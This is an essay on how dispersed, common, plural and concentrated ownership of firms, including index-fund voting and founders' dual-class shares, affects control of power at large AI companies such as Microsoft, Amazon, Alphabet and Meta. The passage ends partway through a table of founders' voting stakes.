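# Dispersed and concentrated ownership of firms as a check on concentrated power

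## What power does owning a firm give?

A firm's ownership structure is who holds its shares and what votes those shares carry. Some companies have millions of small shareholders, while others are controlled by a founder or owned by their workers, a government or a foundation. Economists and lawyers have debated these arrangements for almost a century, mostly over which ones make firms perform well. Ownership also matters politically, since it affects who can use a large firm's power and who can stop them. AI researchers have taken up this issue because a few companies build the most capable AI systems and own much of the hardware that runs them.

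### Control rights and cash-flow rights

Owning a company gives the owner two kinds of rights, which usually come together. Control rights let the owner decide what the firm does wherever law and contract leave the matter open, mostly by electing its board of directors. Cash-flow rights entitle the owner to a share of the firm's profits, or of the sale price if someone buys it.

The theory of control rights starts from the fact that nobody can write a contract that covers every situation. *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, a 1986 paper by the economists Grossman and Hart, divides contractual rights into specific rights, which the parties list, and residual rights, which cover everything else. It defines ownership as the purchase of the residual rights.

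Hart (2017), in *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, illustrates the power of ownership with a power plant that sets up next to a coal mine. Their owners sign a long-term contract on the quantity, quality and price of coal. Ten years later, they discover that ash content matters, because high-ash coal is cheaper to mine but more expensive to burn. The contract does not mention ash, so the mine's owner may deliver high-ash coal and charge heavily for switching, as the plant has no other supplier nearby. If the plant's owner had bought the mine at the start, they could have ordered low-ash coal and fired a manager who refused.

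Hart and Moore (1990), in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, treat the ability to exclude others from using an asset as the only right its owner has. This right gives the owner influence over people, because workers who need the asset to be productive will act partly in the interest of whoever can later exclude them from it. Hart and Moore also point out that a firm can get a share of another firm's profits by contract, and needs to buy the other firm only if it wants control.

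Shareholders influence a firm's decisions by electing its directors. For example, an invented company, Larkfield Robotics, makes $10 million a year and has 1,000 shares, each with one vote. Its founder owns 200 shares, a pension fund owns 150, and 650 people own one each. The shareholders elect each of the five directors in a separate vote, by a majority of the votes cast. The directors appoint and can dismiss the chief executive, who decides what Larkfield makes, whom it hires and which contracts it signs.

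Because each seat goes to a majority, 501 of the 1,000 votes are enough to fill the whole board. In practice it takes fewer, because some shareholders don't vote. If only 260 of the small holders vote, the total is 610, and the founder and the pension fund can fill every seat with their 350 votes. The two of them then choose all of the management while collecting 35 percent of the profit.

If each of the founder's shares carried ten votes, an arrangement called dual-class shares, the founder would have 2,000 of the 2,800 votes, or 71 percent, but would still receive only $2 million of the $10 million profit. The founder could use these control rights to have Larkfield overpay by $5 million for another business that the founder owns outright. Shareholders would bear the loss in proportion to their cash-flow rights, so the founder would lose $1 million as a shareholder but gain $5 million as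 the seller. The other shareholders would lose $4 million and would not have enough votes to replace the board.

Some legal scholars hold that shareholders own only their shares, not the corporation. The economist Eugene Fama called ownership of the firm "an irrelevant concept" in 1980, arguing that a firm is just a web of contracts. Langlois (2026), in *The Corporation as an Evolved Organizational Design*, reviews the dispute and defends the traditional view that shareholders own the corporation. He replies that contracts can't cover every situation, so somebody must have the right to decide when they don't. That reply seems sufficient for the study of power, because shareholders can vote to replace the board whether or not they are called owners.

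### Power over what?

*Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, by Stead and Hobbs, defines power as an actor's ability to get the outcomes it favours, even when others resist. Controlling a firm can give several kinds of power, and having more of one does not necessarily mean having more of the others.

Control rights give direct power over the firm, including the power to close a plant, sell a division, drop a safety test or replace the chief executive. Power over prices and wages depends much more on rivals. Someone who owned all 1,000 Larkfield shares could double the price of its robots or underpay its engineers, but with ten other robot makers in the market, the customers and engineers would leave. If Larkfield were the only robot maker, spreading its shares among a million people would not help its customers.

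The people who control a firm can gain political power by using its money, its information and the state's reliance on it. *Extreme power concentration*, an overview by the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, describes an extreme case in which AI companies supply most of a government's revenue. Governments now have a selfish reason to look after their citizens, who work and pay taxes. In that case the reason would weaken, even with elections still in place.

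Owning a firm can also give power over a capability that others depend on, as with the coal mine. Several suppliers to the AI industry are in this position. Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia's chips made up 83 percent of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90 percent of the world's most advanced semiconductors, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. The owner of such a firm may get its way without raising prices, by threatening to withhold supply or change its terms. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) argues that the problem is worst where people can't understand a decision, negotiate the conditions, switch provider or obtain a review.

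### What "diversified ownership" can mean

People who want to limit corporate power often call for more diversified ownership, a phrase that covers three arrangements that have little in common.

Dispersed ownership means that many shareholders own a firm and none has a large stake. Larkfield would have dispersed ownership if the founder and the pension fund sold their shares to another 350 small investors. No shareholder could then dominate the company, but perhaps none would bother to supervise the chief executive.

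Common ownership means that the same investors hold significant stakes in several competing firms. If Larkfield's pension fund also owns 15 percent of every other robot maker, its investments are well diversified, but power over the industry has not spread at all. The fund also has less reason to want a price war.

Plural ownership divides control of a firm among different kinds of owner. Larkfield's workers might elect two directors, its investors two and its customers one, so that no group could fill a majority of seats alone. Many economists are wary of this. Langlois follows the legal scholar Henry Hansmann in describing a firm as formally controlled by one class of participants, while everyone else deals with it by contract. That class can be the workers, the customers or the suppliers. On this view, an ordinary company is a cooperative of investors.

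Hart and Moore use a yacht to illustrate a drawback of splitting control. Suppose the chef owned the galley and the skipper owned the hull, each useless without the other. A tycoon who entertains aboard would have to strike a deal with both. If the tycoon's effort adds 240 to the value of the cruises, and everyone who must consent takes an equal share, the tycoon keeps 80. If the chef owned the whole yacht, the tycoon would bargain only with the chef and keep 120, and so would have more reason to make the effort. To an economist the split is wasteful, but it appeals to someone worried about concentrated power because it requires several people's consent, which is also what causes the waste.

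### Entrenchment and capture

One way any of these structures can fail is entrenchment, which means that those in control can no longer be removed, however they perform. Larkfield's founder, with 71 percent of the votes, is entrenched. Changes in the law can have a similar effect across many companies at once. In *Who Will Control AI?*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Financial Reform, Renta (2025) argues that venture capitalists, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and others have won changes to American state corporate law that strengthen corporate insiders.

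Capture means that a body meant to act for one group comes to serve another. A workers' director whose next promotion depends on the chief executive is easy to capture, as is a regulator who hopes for a job in the industry. A check can also lapse. When Google bought the AI laboratory DeepMind in 2014, it agreed to put any artificial general intelligence the laboratory built under an independent ethics board. According to Lovely, in *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak*, that board met in 2015 and did not meet again.

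The remedies for the two failures conflict. The obvious way to protect directors from outside pressure is to make them hard to dismiss, but this entrenches them. Making them easy to dismiss gives whoever can dismiss them influence over them.

### What happens when the staff become replaceable

Control rights have always given a firm's owner power only so far as other people can replace those who run it. Hart observes that buying the coal mine in his example would not be worth much if its manager were indispensable, because the manager, now an employee instead of the owner, could still demand a huge raise for switching to low-ash coal.

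AI laboratories have depended on people who are very hard to replace. Brookings' *Researchers United?*, a venture capitalist's commentary from early 2025, cites one technologist's guess that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model. It also recalls that when OpenAI's board used its formal right to dismiss the chief executive in November 2023, staff threatened to leave en masse and got him reinstated. The episode is good evidence that employees can override control rights, but poor evidence that they will use that strength against concentrated power, since they defeated the body that was supposed to supervise the chief executive.

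Employees have also had mixed success in opposing military work. In 2018 they pushed Google to abandon Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to bring AI into drone operations (Morningstar, *Google DeepMind UK staff move to unionise over military AI use*); the data company Palantir took over the contract. In 2024, Lovely reports, Google fired 50 employees who had protested against a contract with the Israeli government. In 2026 more than 600 employees signed a letter against classified work, and Google made its deal with the Pentagon anyway. DeepMind's British staff then sought union recognition, which the company declined to grant voluntarily (Alliance News, *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks*, 2026). As of December 1, a union election covering 1,200 London employees had not yet taken place, and Steinhorn's *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (2026) reports that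 organisers want a right to refuse projects on ethical grounds.

All of this leverage depends on workers being hard to replace. In interviews for *When Your Boss Is an AI Bot* (2025), a study of AI stand-ins for managers, both managers and workers expected that people who refused to work with such systems would be replaced by more willing colleagues. One worker made an exception for industries where talent is scarce. According to Lovely, if AI researchers succeed in building systems that can do AI research, they will lose their leverage first, and everyone else will lose theirs later.

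80,000 Hours notes that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that running Amazon takes 1.5 million. Anyone in charge of so many people has to persuade them that the work is at least tolerable. Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought told the podcast host Zershaaneh Qureshi that this limits how extreme a project can be, and that she expects the limit to disappear once AI systems can do the work. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) adds that unions lose leverage as soon as employers have AI alternatives to human workers, which could happen well before full automation. Stead and Hobbs extend the argument to the top of the firm, where leaders have had to rely on boards and senior executives but might instead use loyal AI systems to carry out their will.

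If this is right, shareholders' votes matter more than they used to. A chief executive who needs no staff can still be fired by the board, and the board still answers to shareholders. Without engineers who might refuse orders, the holders of control rights are the main people inside the firm who can say no. Their power still depends on the formal chain of control continuing to work. A board that gets all its information from AI systems under the chief executive's command may keep the right to dismiss the chief executive but never see a reason to use it. The argument also assumes that AI replaces employees broadly, including those with scarce skills, and it weakens the more employees remain hard to replace.

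### The case that ownership is secondary

A sceptic can argue that shareholders matter little, because competition law, labour law and safety rules bind a firm whoever holds its votes. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal study, points out that people will keep the power to vote and to regulate AI. 80,000 Hours, despite its worries, allows that these checks may be enough. On this view, the electorate, the press and civil society will fight to keep their influence, and competition will spread the capability if no developer gains a lasting lead. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* seeks remedies in European law, including the Digital Markets Act and the AI Act, and in people's practical ability to contest decisions.

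The state can also overpower a firm whose controllers mean well. Early in 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models without guarantees against domestic mass surveillance and lethal autonomous weapons. Lovely writes that the Trump administration responded by labelling the company a supply chain risk, and that seven other companies, including Google and OpenAI, agreed to "any lawful use" of their models. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) concludes that even the most principled corporate document cannot constrain state power, and that authority over AI belongs in public institutions.

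The sceptic has a strong case on prices and wages, where a competitor or a regulator usually has more effect than a change of shareholders could. The Pentagon dispute supports both sides. One company's refusal did not stop the Pentagon from getting AI for classified work, but those who controlled each company decided whether to refuse, and they decided differently. Laws, like contracts, have gaps because nobody foresees everything, and the holders of control rights decide what the gaps leave open. AI is changing fast enough to make those gaps wide. Handing the decisions to the state does not remove the problem either. Hadshar warns that government oversight of AI laboratories may make it harder for a company to seize power but easier for officials to abuse theirs.

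## Does spreading shares among many owners spread control?

When nobody owns much of a company, no shareholder can run it alone. The lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means argued in *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932) that the managers run it instead. They classed 44 percent of the 200 largest American companies outside finance, with 58 percent of the group's wealth, as controlled by their managers. At AT&T, the Pennsylvania Railroad and U.S. Steel, the largest shareholder had less than 1 percent of the stock.

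Part of their explanation was the voting procedure. A small shareholder could ignore the annual meeting or sign a proxy, a form that lets someone else cast the vote. Management chose that person, and so got the votes it needed to stay in office.

Later economists added an explanation based on incentives. Suppose the 1,000 shares of Larkfield, the fictional robot maker, belong to 1,000 different people, and its chief executive wastes $1 million a year. Proving the waste and campaigning for new directors would cost $20,000. Stopping the waste would be worth only $1,000 a year to each shareholder, so nobody acting alone has a reason to pay for the campaign, although the group would recover the cost fifty times over in the first year. A pension fund with 150 shares would gain $150,000 a year and might well pay for it.

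Many large companies never had such dispersed ownership. The economist Clifford Holderness found in 2009 that 96 percent of a representative sample of American public companies had at least one shareholder who owned 5 percent or more of the shares. The argument still applies to companies that have no such shareholder, or whose large shareholders have little reason to use their votes.

### How American law kept owners weak

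Berle and Means saw dispersion as a by-product of size, since a big enough company outgrows any family's fortune. The law professor Mark Roe objected in *Strong Managers, Weak Owners* (1994) that banks and insurers could have held the large stakes that families couldn't, as they did in Germany and Japan, if American law had allowed it. The law kept most banks small and local for much of the country's history, and later restricted their dealings in shares. New York barred life insurers from owning stock in 1906, after a scandal about their influence. The Investment Company Act of 1940 discouraged mutual funds from taking big positions in single companies.

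Roe's explanation is political. Much of the public distrusted Wall Street, small-town bankers wanted protection from big-city rivals, and politicians responded to both. Corporate managers gained the power that financiers might have had over industry, although nobody had set out to strengthen managers.

Britain doesn't fit this thesis well. Its insurers and pension funds faced no comparable bans, yet British companies also ended up with dispersed shareholders. Roe's account therefore works better as a history of the United States than as a general theory of why ownership disperses. It is still a useful warning for anyone who wants to limit power by breaking up shareholdings, because the power that large shareholders lose passes to someone else.

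### The power of one block among many small holders

A shareholder with 20 percent of the votes can have more than 20 percent of the power if all the other shareholders have tiny stakes. Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik proposed a way to measure voting power in 1954. In their index, voters join the "yes" side one at a time, in random order, and each voter's power is the probability that their vote produces a majority.

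Take one blockholder with a share *w* of the votes, below one half, and a very large number of small holders who share the remaining 1 − *w*. When the blockholder joins, some fraction *t* of the small votes has already arrived, and *t* is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The blockholder is decisive if the side had less than half the votes before and has at least half afterwards:

*t*(1 − *w*) < ½ ≤ *t*(1 − *w*) + *w*

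This holds when *t* lies between (½ − *w*)/(1 − *w*) and ½/(1 − *w*). The blockholder's power index is the distance between those limits, *w*/(1 − *w*).

If one shareholder has a 20 percent block, for example, the small holders have the other 80 percentage points. The blockholder decides the outcome when between 30 and 50 of those points are already in favor, which is a range of 20 points out of 80, or 25 percent of the time. A holder with a 40 percent block decides when the small holders supply between 10 and 50 of their 60 points, and so has 67 percent of the power.

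Low turnout increases the blockholder's power further. If a fraction *q* of the small shareholders' votes is cast, and a majority of votes cast is enough to win, the index becomes *w*/(*q*(1 − *w*)), up to a maximum of 1.

| Block's share of all votes | Power if everyone votes | Power if half the small votes come in |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | 22% |
| 20% | 25% | 50% |
| 30% | 43% | 86% |
| 40% | 67% | 100% |

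In Microsoft's director elections, only votes cast count, so abstentions have no effect (Microsoft, 2025). If a company instead required a majority of all shares, not voting would have the same effect as voting no.

The formula assumes a single block and a yes-or-no vote. It also assumes that any level of support among the small holders is as likely as any other, which is more doubtful. If each small holder tossed a coin, their votes would split almost equally, and even a small block would nearly always decide the outcome. If they reliably backed management, a block opposed to management would almost never win. A second blockholder also changes the result, since the two may combine or oppose each other. The index is therefore a benchmark for how far a block's power can exceed its share of the votes, but it predicts particular elections poorly.

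### From millions of savers to a few voting desks

Financial firms now hold many of the shares that Berle and Means found dispersed among small owners. An index fund buys shares in every company on a list, such as the S&P 500, roughly in proportion to each company's value. Savers own units of the fund, the fund owns the shares, and the firm that manages the fund usually casts the votes. Bua, Dosi and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Corporate financialization in the age of asset managers* that asset managers of all kinds hold 40 percent of the top 15 percent of the world's listed equity. A company can have millions of ultimate investors while a few management firms cast most of the votes.

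The law professor John Coates wrote in a 2018 paper and a later book that about a dozen people might soon have practical power over most American public companies. He called this "the problem of twelve". In *The Specter of the Giant Three* (2019), Lucian Bebchuk and Scott Hirst estimated that BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, often called the Big Three, together cast about 25 percent of the votes at S&P 500 companies, and projected that their share would reach 41 percent within two decades. If the three voted as one against many small shareholders, those shares would give them 33 and 69 percent of the power to decide majority votes.

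Stewardship teams at large asset managers handle a large volume of votes. In 2025, BlackRock's main stewardship team voted on 154,000 proposals at 16,500 meetings. State Street Investment Management's *Stewardship report 2025* (2026) counts votes on more than 217,000 proposals at 24,600 meetings.

Defenders of these firms usually say they are passive. State Street says it does not try to change or influence control of any company. It supported about 82 percent of management's proposals in 2025 and sided with management on about 92 percent of shareholders' proposals. Its policy rules out supporting shareholder proposals that would impose a change of strategy, such as phasing out a product, or that concern a topic the company has not judged material to its business. An investor who wanted an AI developer to withdraw a dangerous model could therefore expect little help from State Street under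 its standard policy.

Bebchuk and Hirst, in a companion paper, explain why index funds defer to managers so much. Suppose a fund manager charges 0.05 percent a year and good stewardship adds $100 million to the value of one of the fund's holdings. The manager's fees rise by $50,000 a year. The fund's savers keep nearly all the gain, and savers in competing funds that track the same index benefit too, even though those funds did no work. An index fund manager thus has as many votes as a blockholder but incentives close to those of a small shareholder. Bua and colleagues add that the threat to sell has lost much of its force, because index funds have to keep holding the companies in their index.

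That reply answers the fear that three firms secretly run American industry. It is much less reassuring about managers, who can count on a large bloc of votes that backs them by habit. The bloc can also turn. In 2021 a hedge fund called Engine No. 1, with about 0.02 percent of ExxonMobil, won three seats on its board after each of the Big Three supported some of its candidates. The law professors Ronald Gilson and Jeffrey Gordon describe such institutions as "rationally reticent", meaning that they seldom start a fight but will judge one that somebody else brings. (Economists also dispute whether the funds' stakes in rival companies raise prices.)

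A few voting teams at large fund managers are also easier to capture than millions of shareholders. In February 2025, staff at America's Securities and Exchange Commission warned that big investors who press companies too hard may have to file the more burdensome disclosures required of investors who seek control. BlackRock and Vanguard then briefly suspended their meetings with companies, without the regulator needing to persuade any of the savers whose money they manage.

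### Handing the votes back

All three firms now let some investors choose how the fund votes their portion of its shares, which is called pass-through voting. Most individual savers pick a general policy from a short menu, and the manager applies it to each proposal.

Take-up has grown fast from a very low base. Vanguard (2026) reported that 507,000 investors took part in 2026, up from 82,000 a year earlier, and that the assets involved rose from $9 billion to $151 billion. But eligible assets also grew, from $264 billion (Vanguard 2025) to about $4 trillion, so the participating share rose only from about 3.4 to 3.8 percent. About 22 million investors were eligible (Vanguard 2026), so roughly one in forty took part. Vanguard plans to include all its American equity index funds in 2027.

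Uptake is higher at BlackRock. At the end of June 2026, clients with $923 billion were using its programme, which was 23 percent of the $3.96 trillion eligible and about a tenth of all its index equity. Its eligible clients include large institutions, some with their own voting staff, which probably accounts for much of the difference. Even so, BlackRock's *Investment stewardship voting spotlight* reports that clients with more than three quarters of its public equity assets leave voting to its standard policies. State Street Global Advisors (2025), as State Street's fund business was then called, reported 63 percent growth in adoption among American fund investors, but this means little without the starting level.

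Judging by the policies savers have chosen at Vanguard, pass-through voting does little to weaken management. In 2026, 38 percent of selections, weighted by assets, went to a policy of voting with the company's board, up from 24 percent in 2025. Another 28 percent went to Vanguard's own policy, 22 percent to a policy focused on shareholder wealth, and 12 percent to one focused on environmental and social issues. These figures cover only savers who made a choice, who may not resemble those who ignored the offer.

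It can also move discretion from one professional to another, because consultancies such as Glass Lewis and Egan-Jones write several of the policies on offer. Nearly 80 retirement plan sponsors, typically employers, also take part in Vanguard's programme, and more than a million workers save through their plans.

### Whose savings?

Even if funds passed every vote back to households, households would receive votes in proportion to the money they had invested. In the United States, the richest tenth would get nearly nine votes in ten. Eldar and Van Loo report in *Unequal Ownership* that the bottom 90 percent of households held about 22 percent of public company ownership in 2000 and about 11 percent according to data from March 2022. More households own some stock than before, mainly through retirement accounts, but their holdings are small.

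Eldar and Van Loo think this distribution affects how firms behave as well as who gets the profits. Suppose a household buys 1 percent of a company's output and owns 1 percent of its shares. The household gets back as profit whatever it pays in higher prices, so it has no reason to want monopoly prices. A household that owns many shares but buys little does have a reason to want them. Eldar and Van Loo show that in standard economic models, a firm owned by its customers charges the same price as a firm in a perfectly competitive market. They concede that this works only to the extent that managers attend to what owners want, which Berle and Means doubted.

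The British think tank Common Wealth wants asset managers to vote only on instruction from the people whose money they hold, a reform known as pass-through voting. It also warns that this reform alone could entrench inequality by making it look legitimate, since richer people would still have more votes. That criticism seems right if the aim is democracy. But the reform could still do some good as a check on the voting power of three firms, because even a wealthy tenth of American households is a far larger and more divided group than those firms' staff.

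### Microsoft and Amazon

Two of the largest companies in AI have no majority holder. The Investing.com page *Microsoft Corporation (MSFT)* listed Vanguard with 9.67 percent of Microsoft's shares in early 2026, BlackRock with 7.96 percent and State Street with 4.04 percent. The next four institutions together held about 10 percent. The Big Three's combined 21.7 percent would give them a power index of 28 percent if they voted as one and every other holder were small.

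In 1965 the legal scholar Henry Manne made the classic reply to Berle and Means, that takeovers discipline managers when shareholders don't. Bad management depresses the share price until somebody buys control cheaply and replaces the managers. Such a takeover is hard to imagine at a company worth about $3 trillion, where even a 5 percent stake costs $150 billion. Investors can influence a company with less money through persuasion. In 2013 the investment firm ValueAct, which owned less than 1 percent of Microsoft, obtained the promise of a board seat.

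Small shareholders have a weaker tool, the shareholder proposal, which is usually advisory. A congregation of Catholic sisters and 55 other investors have asked Microsoft to report on whether customers, including armed forces, use its AI and cloud services to violate human rights. Together they own more than $300 million of stock, or about one ten-thousandth of the company. The proposal won more than 26 percent support in 2025, according to Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026), and goes to another vote on December 8, 2026. If the Big Three all opposed it and everyone voted, it would need 64 percent of the remaining votes to pass.

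Shareholders may be losing their ability to put proposals on company ballots. Average support for their proposals rose to 27.9 percent in 2026, but the number of proposals kept falling (Randall 2026, *Shareholder support rebounds even as proxy proposals hit new low*). The SEC has moved to rescind Rule 14a-8, which requires companies to put qualifying proposals on the ballot. McRitchie (2026), in *Lobby Day*, urges Congress to oppose the change. Microsoft has agreed to preserve shareholders' proposal rights through 2027 whatever happens to the rule (Holloway 2026, *Microsoft to preserve shareholder proposal rights through 2027*), but such rights are a poor check on management if they depend on its agreement.

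Amazon differs in that its founder is one of its largest shareholders. As of August 2026, the data site Simply Wall St listed Jeff Bezos with 8.15 percent of the shares, BlackRock with 6.94 percent and Vanguard Capital Management, a Vanguard subsidiary, with 6.4 percent. Bezos also chairs the board, which probably gives him more influence than his votes alone would. In 2026 a trade union fund proposed that Amazon require an independent chair. It pointed out that Bezos is co-chief executive of Project Prometheus, an AI company that might compete or do business with Amazon, and that Amazon had signed a $2.7 billion launch agreement with his rocket company, Blue Origin. Amazon (2026) advised shareholders to vote against the proposal, saying that independent directors already review such deals.

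The same ballot shows how division among shareholders can leave the decision to management. Some shareholders asked Amazon to report on how its data centres affect its climate commitments, others asked what those commitments cost, and the board opposed both proposals.

Bezos is not entrenched, however. Amazon's directors stand for election every year and need a majority, and shareholders can call special meetings to nominate replacements, though doing so would take a coalition. The ten largest holders owned 36 percent of the stock in May 2026, according to the Star-Telegram's *Who owns Amazon?*, and Bezos was the largest of the ten.

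## What does concentrated control protect, and what does it entrench?

Mark Zuckerberg cannot lose a shareholder vote at Meta, and neither can Elon Musk at SpaceX, whereas Jeff Bezos could lose one at Amazon. The two founders of Alphabet, Google's parent company, can lose only if they disagree with each other. Controlling owners are unusual among big American companies but normal in much of the world.

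In *Corporate Ownership Around the World* (1999), the economists Rafael La Porta, Florencio Lopez-de-Silanes and Andrei Shleifer traced the votes in the 20 largest listed companies in each of 27 richer economies through any holding companies to an ultimate owner. They counted anyone with at least 20 percent of the votes as controlling the company. By that test, 36 percent of the companies had no controlling owner, families or individuals controlled 30 percent, and states controlled 18 percent. None of the 20 British companies had a controlling owner, while families controlled all 20 Mexican ones. The 20 percent threshold is low, since someone with a fifth of the votes can still be outvoted, although low turnout makes that less likely.

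### The case for a controlling owner

A controlling owner, like Larkfield's pension fund, can have enough at stake to make watching the managers worthwhile. This argument is strongest when the owner and the manager are different people, as at Alphabet, where Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold most of the votes and Sundar Pichai runs the company. It is much weaker at Meta and SpaceX, whose controlling shareholders are also their chief executives and would have to supervise themselves.

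Controlling owners can also be patient. When John Graham, Campbell Harvey and Shiva Rajgopal surveyed 401 financial executives for a 2005 paper, 78 percent said they would sacrifice some of their company's economic value to report smoother earnings. A founder whom nobody can dismiss has less need to please investors every quarter.

Meta's history gives this argument some support. According to Meta's *2026 Proxy Statement*, $100 of its stock bought at the end of 2020 was worth $123 a year later and only $44 a year after that. Altimeter Capital, a shareholder, publicly urged Zuckerberg to limit spending on virtual worlds to $5 billion a year. He cut jobs, but the division responsible for virtual worlds still lost $16 billion in 2023. By the end of 2025 the original $100 had grown to $243, so investors who kept their shares through the slump did well, though the same $100 invested in Meta's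 peer group would have grown to $445.

Control also keeps out unwanted buyers. If an AI developer delayed a profitable model for safety tests, its share price might fall and attract a bidder who would skip the tests. A founder with a majority could refuse to sell. But nobody could overrule the same founder if they decided to skip the tests, so the public benefits from this protection only if the founder's judgment is good.

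Studies have found that family firms perform better under their founders than under the founders' descendants. Ronald Anderson and David Reeb (2003) found that family firms in the S&P 500 outperformed others between 1992 and 1999. Among Fortune 500 companies from 1994 to 2000, Belén Villalonga and Raphael Amit (2006) found a gain only where the founder was chief executive, or was chairman with a hired chief executive. Companies run by descendants were worth less than comparable companies without a family in control. Dual-class shares and pyramids, which give a family more control than its ownership stake would, reduced the gain from having a founder.

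### How to control more than you own

Suppose a founder keeps 10 of a company's 100 shares, with ten votes each, and the public owns the other 90, with one vote each. The founder has 100 of the 190 votes, or 52.6 percent. If the founder's fraction of the equity is *s* and each founder share carries *k* votes, the founder's share of the votes is

*ks* / (*ks* + 1 − *s*)

If a founder's shares carry *k* votes each and all other shares carry one, the founder holds a majority of the votes after acquiring more than 1/(*k* + 1) of the shares. That threshold is 9.1 percent at ten votes a share and 4.8 percent at twenty. Non-voting stock lowers it further. If half the company's shares carry no vote, a founder with ten-vote shares needs only about 4.5 percent of the company.

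Dual-class shares have become common among technology companies going public. Citing data from the finance professor Jay Ritter, Common Wealth's *Dynamics of Corporate Governance Beyond Ownership in AI* (2024) reports that in every year until 2005, fewer than 15 percent of these companies had dual-class shares. The proportion passed 30 percent in 2015 and stayed above 40 percent in the early 2020s. Anthropic's filing to go public creates five classes of common stock and offers only one for sale, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

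A pyramid achieves the same separation with ordinary one-vote shares. A family owns 51 percent of company A, which owns 51 percent of company B, which owns 51 percent of company C. The family elects A's board, A's board decides how to vote its shares in B, and B's board does the same in C. The family therefore controls C completely. But if C pays out $100 million in dividends and each company passes on what it receives, B gets $51 million, A gets $26 million and the family gets $13.3 million:

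0.51 × 0.51 × 0.51 ≈ 0.133

A fourth level would cut the family's share to less than 7 percent. If the family used ten-vote shares, it could own 10 percent at each of three levels and control C while being entitled to only a thousandth of C's cash flow.

The gap gives the family a reason to move money up the pyramid, a practice economists call tunnelling. If C overpays A by $10 million for land, the family loses $1.3 million through its interest in C and gains $5.1 million through its interest in A. Outside investors lower down bear most of the cost. La Porta and his co-authors found pyramids at about a quarter of the companies that had a controlling owner. Pyramids are rare in the United States, partly because of laws passed in the 1930s, so American founders mostly use dual-class shares.

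### What controllers get from control

A private benefit of control is anything a controller gains that other shareholders do not share. Controllers seldom disclose these benefits, so Alexander Dyck and Luigi Zingales (2004) estimated them from 393 sales of controlling blocks in 39 countries. They compared the price per share that buyers paid for each block with the market price just after the announcement. The difference should reflect the private benefits the buyer expects. It averaged 14 percent of the value of the company's equity, and ranged from −4 percent in Japan to 65 percent in Brazil.

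The premium was very low in the United States and Britain. Dyck and Zingales also found lower premiums in countries with better tax enforcement and more newspaper readers, which suggests that outside scrutiny limits what a controller can take. Their method measures only what a buyer will pay for, so it does not capture other reasons that a founder who never sells may have for valuing control of a social network or an AI model.

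Stijn Claessens and colleagues (2002) separated the good effects of a large owner from the bad ones in data on 1,301 listed companies in eight East Asian economies. Companies were worth more when the largest shareholder had a bigger share of the cash flow, and less when there was a wider gap between that shareholder's share of the votes and their smaller share of the cash flow. An owner who has invested heavily seems to benefit other shareholders too, and the harm comes from having more control than the owner's investment would give.

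Randall Morck, Daniel Wolfenzon and Bernard Yeung extended the argument to politics in *Corporate Governance, Economic Entrenchment, and Growth* (2005). They argue that political influence depends more on what people control than on what they own. The family in the example could direct a $1 billion company with an investment of $133 million, and a minister worried about jobs would deal with the family as the head of a billion-dollar company. If a few such families control much of an economy, they can lobby for weak investor protection and shallow capital markets, which make it harder for rivals to raise money. Morck, Wolfenzon and Yeung call the result economic entrenchment. In Indonesia and the Philippines, ten families in each country controlled more than half of the stock market's value in 1996.

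Their paper is a review, and they admit that the political part of the argument has large gaps. Causation could run the other way, since families may keep control because courts are too weak to protect them as minority investors. Sweden is also a problem for any simple version of the claim, because it is rich, innovative and democratic even though the Wallenberg family has long controlled many of its largest companies. The mechanism is still plausible, and it needs only a few people with large companies and a government that wants to keep them.

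### Founder control gets worse with age

A founder's insight may be worth a great deal when a company first sells shares and much less 20 years later. Martijn Cremers, Beni Lauterbach and Anete Pajuste tested this in *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation* by matching American dual-class companies with similar companies that had one class of stock. The dual-class companies had higher valuations at first, but the advantage disappeared roughly six to nine years after they went public. Hyunseob Kim and Roni Michaely (2019) found that as dual-class companies aged, their profit margins, labour productivity and innovation fell behind those of single-class companies.

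This evidence is the main support for sunset clauses, which convert high-vote shares into ordinary ones after a fixed time or a specified event. Robert Jackson, then a commissioner at the Securities and Exchange Commission, examined 157 companies that had gone public with dual-class shares over 15 years. Seven or more years after listing, those without a sunset clause traded at a substantial discount to those with one. The comparison is suggestive at best, because few of the companies were that old and founders who accept a sunset may differ from those who refuse. Matching has a related weakness, because investors may let only the most promising founders keep extra votes, and some of the later decline could be exceptional companies becoming ordinary.

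Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel (2017) explain why founders can't be relied on to give up control once it stops being useful. A founder with 13.5 percent of the equity, like Zuckerberg, bears $135 million of every $1 billion the arrangement costs shareholders. If control is worth more than that to the founder personally, the founder will keep it. Bebchuk and Kastiel propose that dual-class shares expire after a period such as 10 or 15 years unless shareholders unconnected to the founder vote to extend them. The Council of Institutional Investors, which represents pension funds and other large investors, has asked stock exchanges to require a limit of seven years.

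Jill Fisch and Steven Davidoff Solomon (2019) object that any fixed date is arbitrary and prefer triggers such as the founder's departure or the sale of most of the founder's stake. Such triggers make sense if the aim is to keep a talented founder and keep control from passing to an heir, but they do little about a founder who stays for decades. A fixed date looks better for limiting power, because it makes the founder removable again whether or not the share price has suffered. Google went public in 2004 and Facebook in 2012. A seven-year limit would have ended their founders' extra votes in 2011 and 2019, before either company released a modern chatbot.

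### Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX

All three companies give their founders ten votes a share and ordinary investors one. But the founders' stakes are very different, according to the companies' filings from April and June 2026.

| Company | Controlling shareholder | Share of voting stock | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | Larry Page and Sergey Brin | 11% | 52.7% |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | 13.5% | 60.8% |
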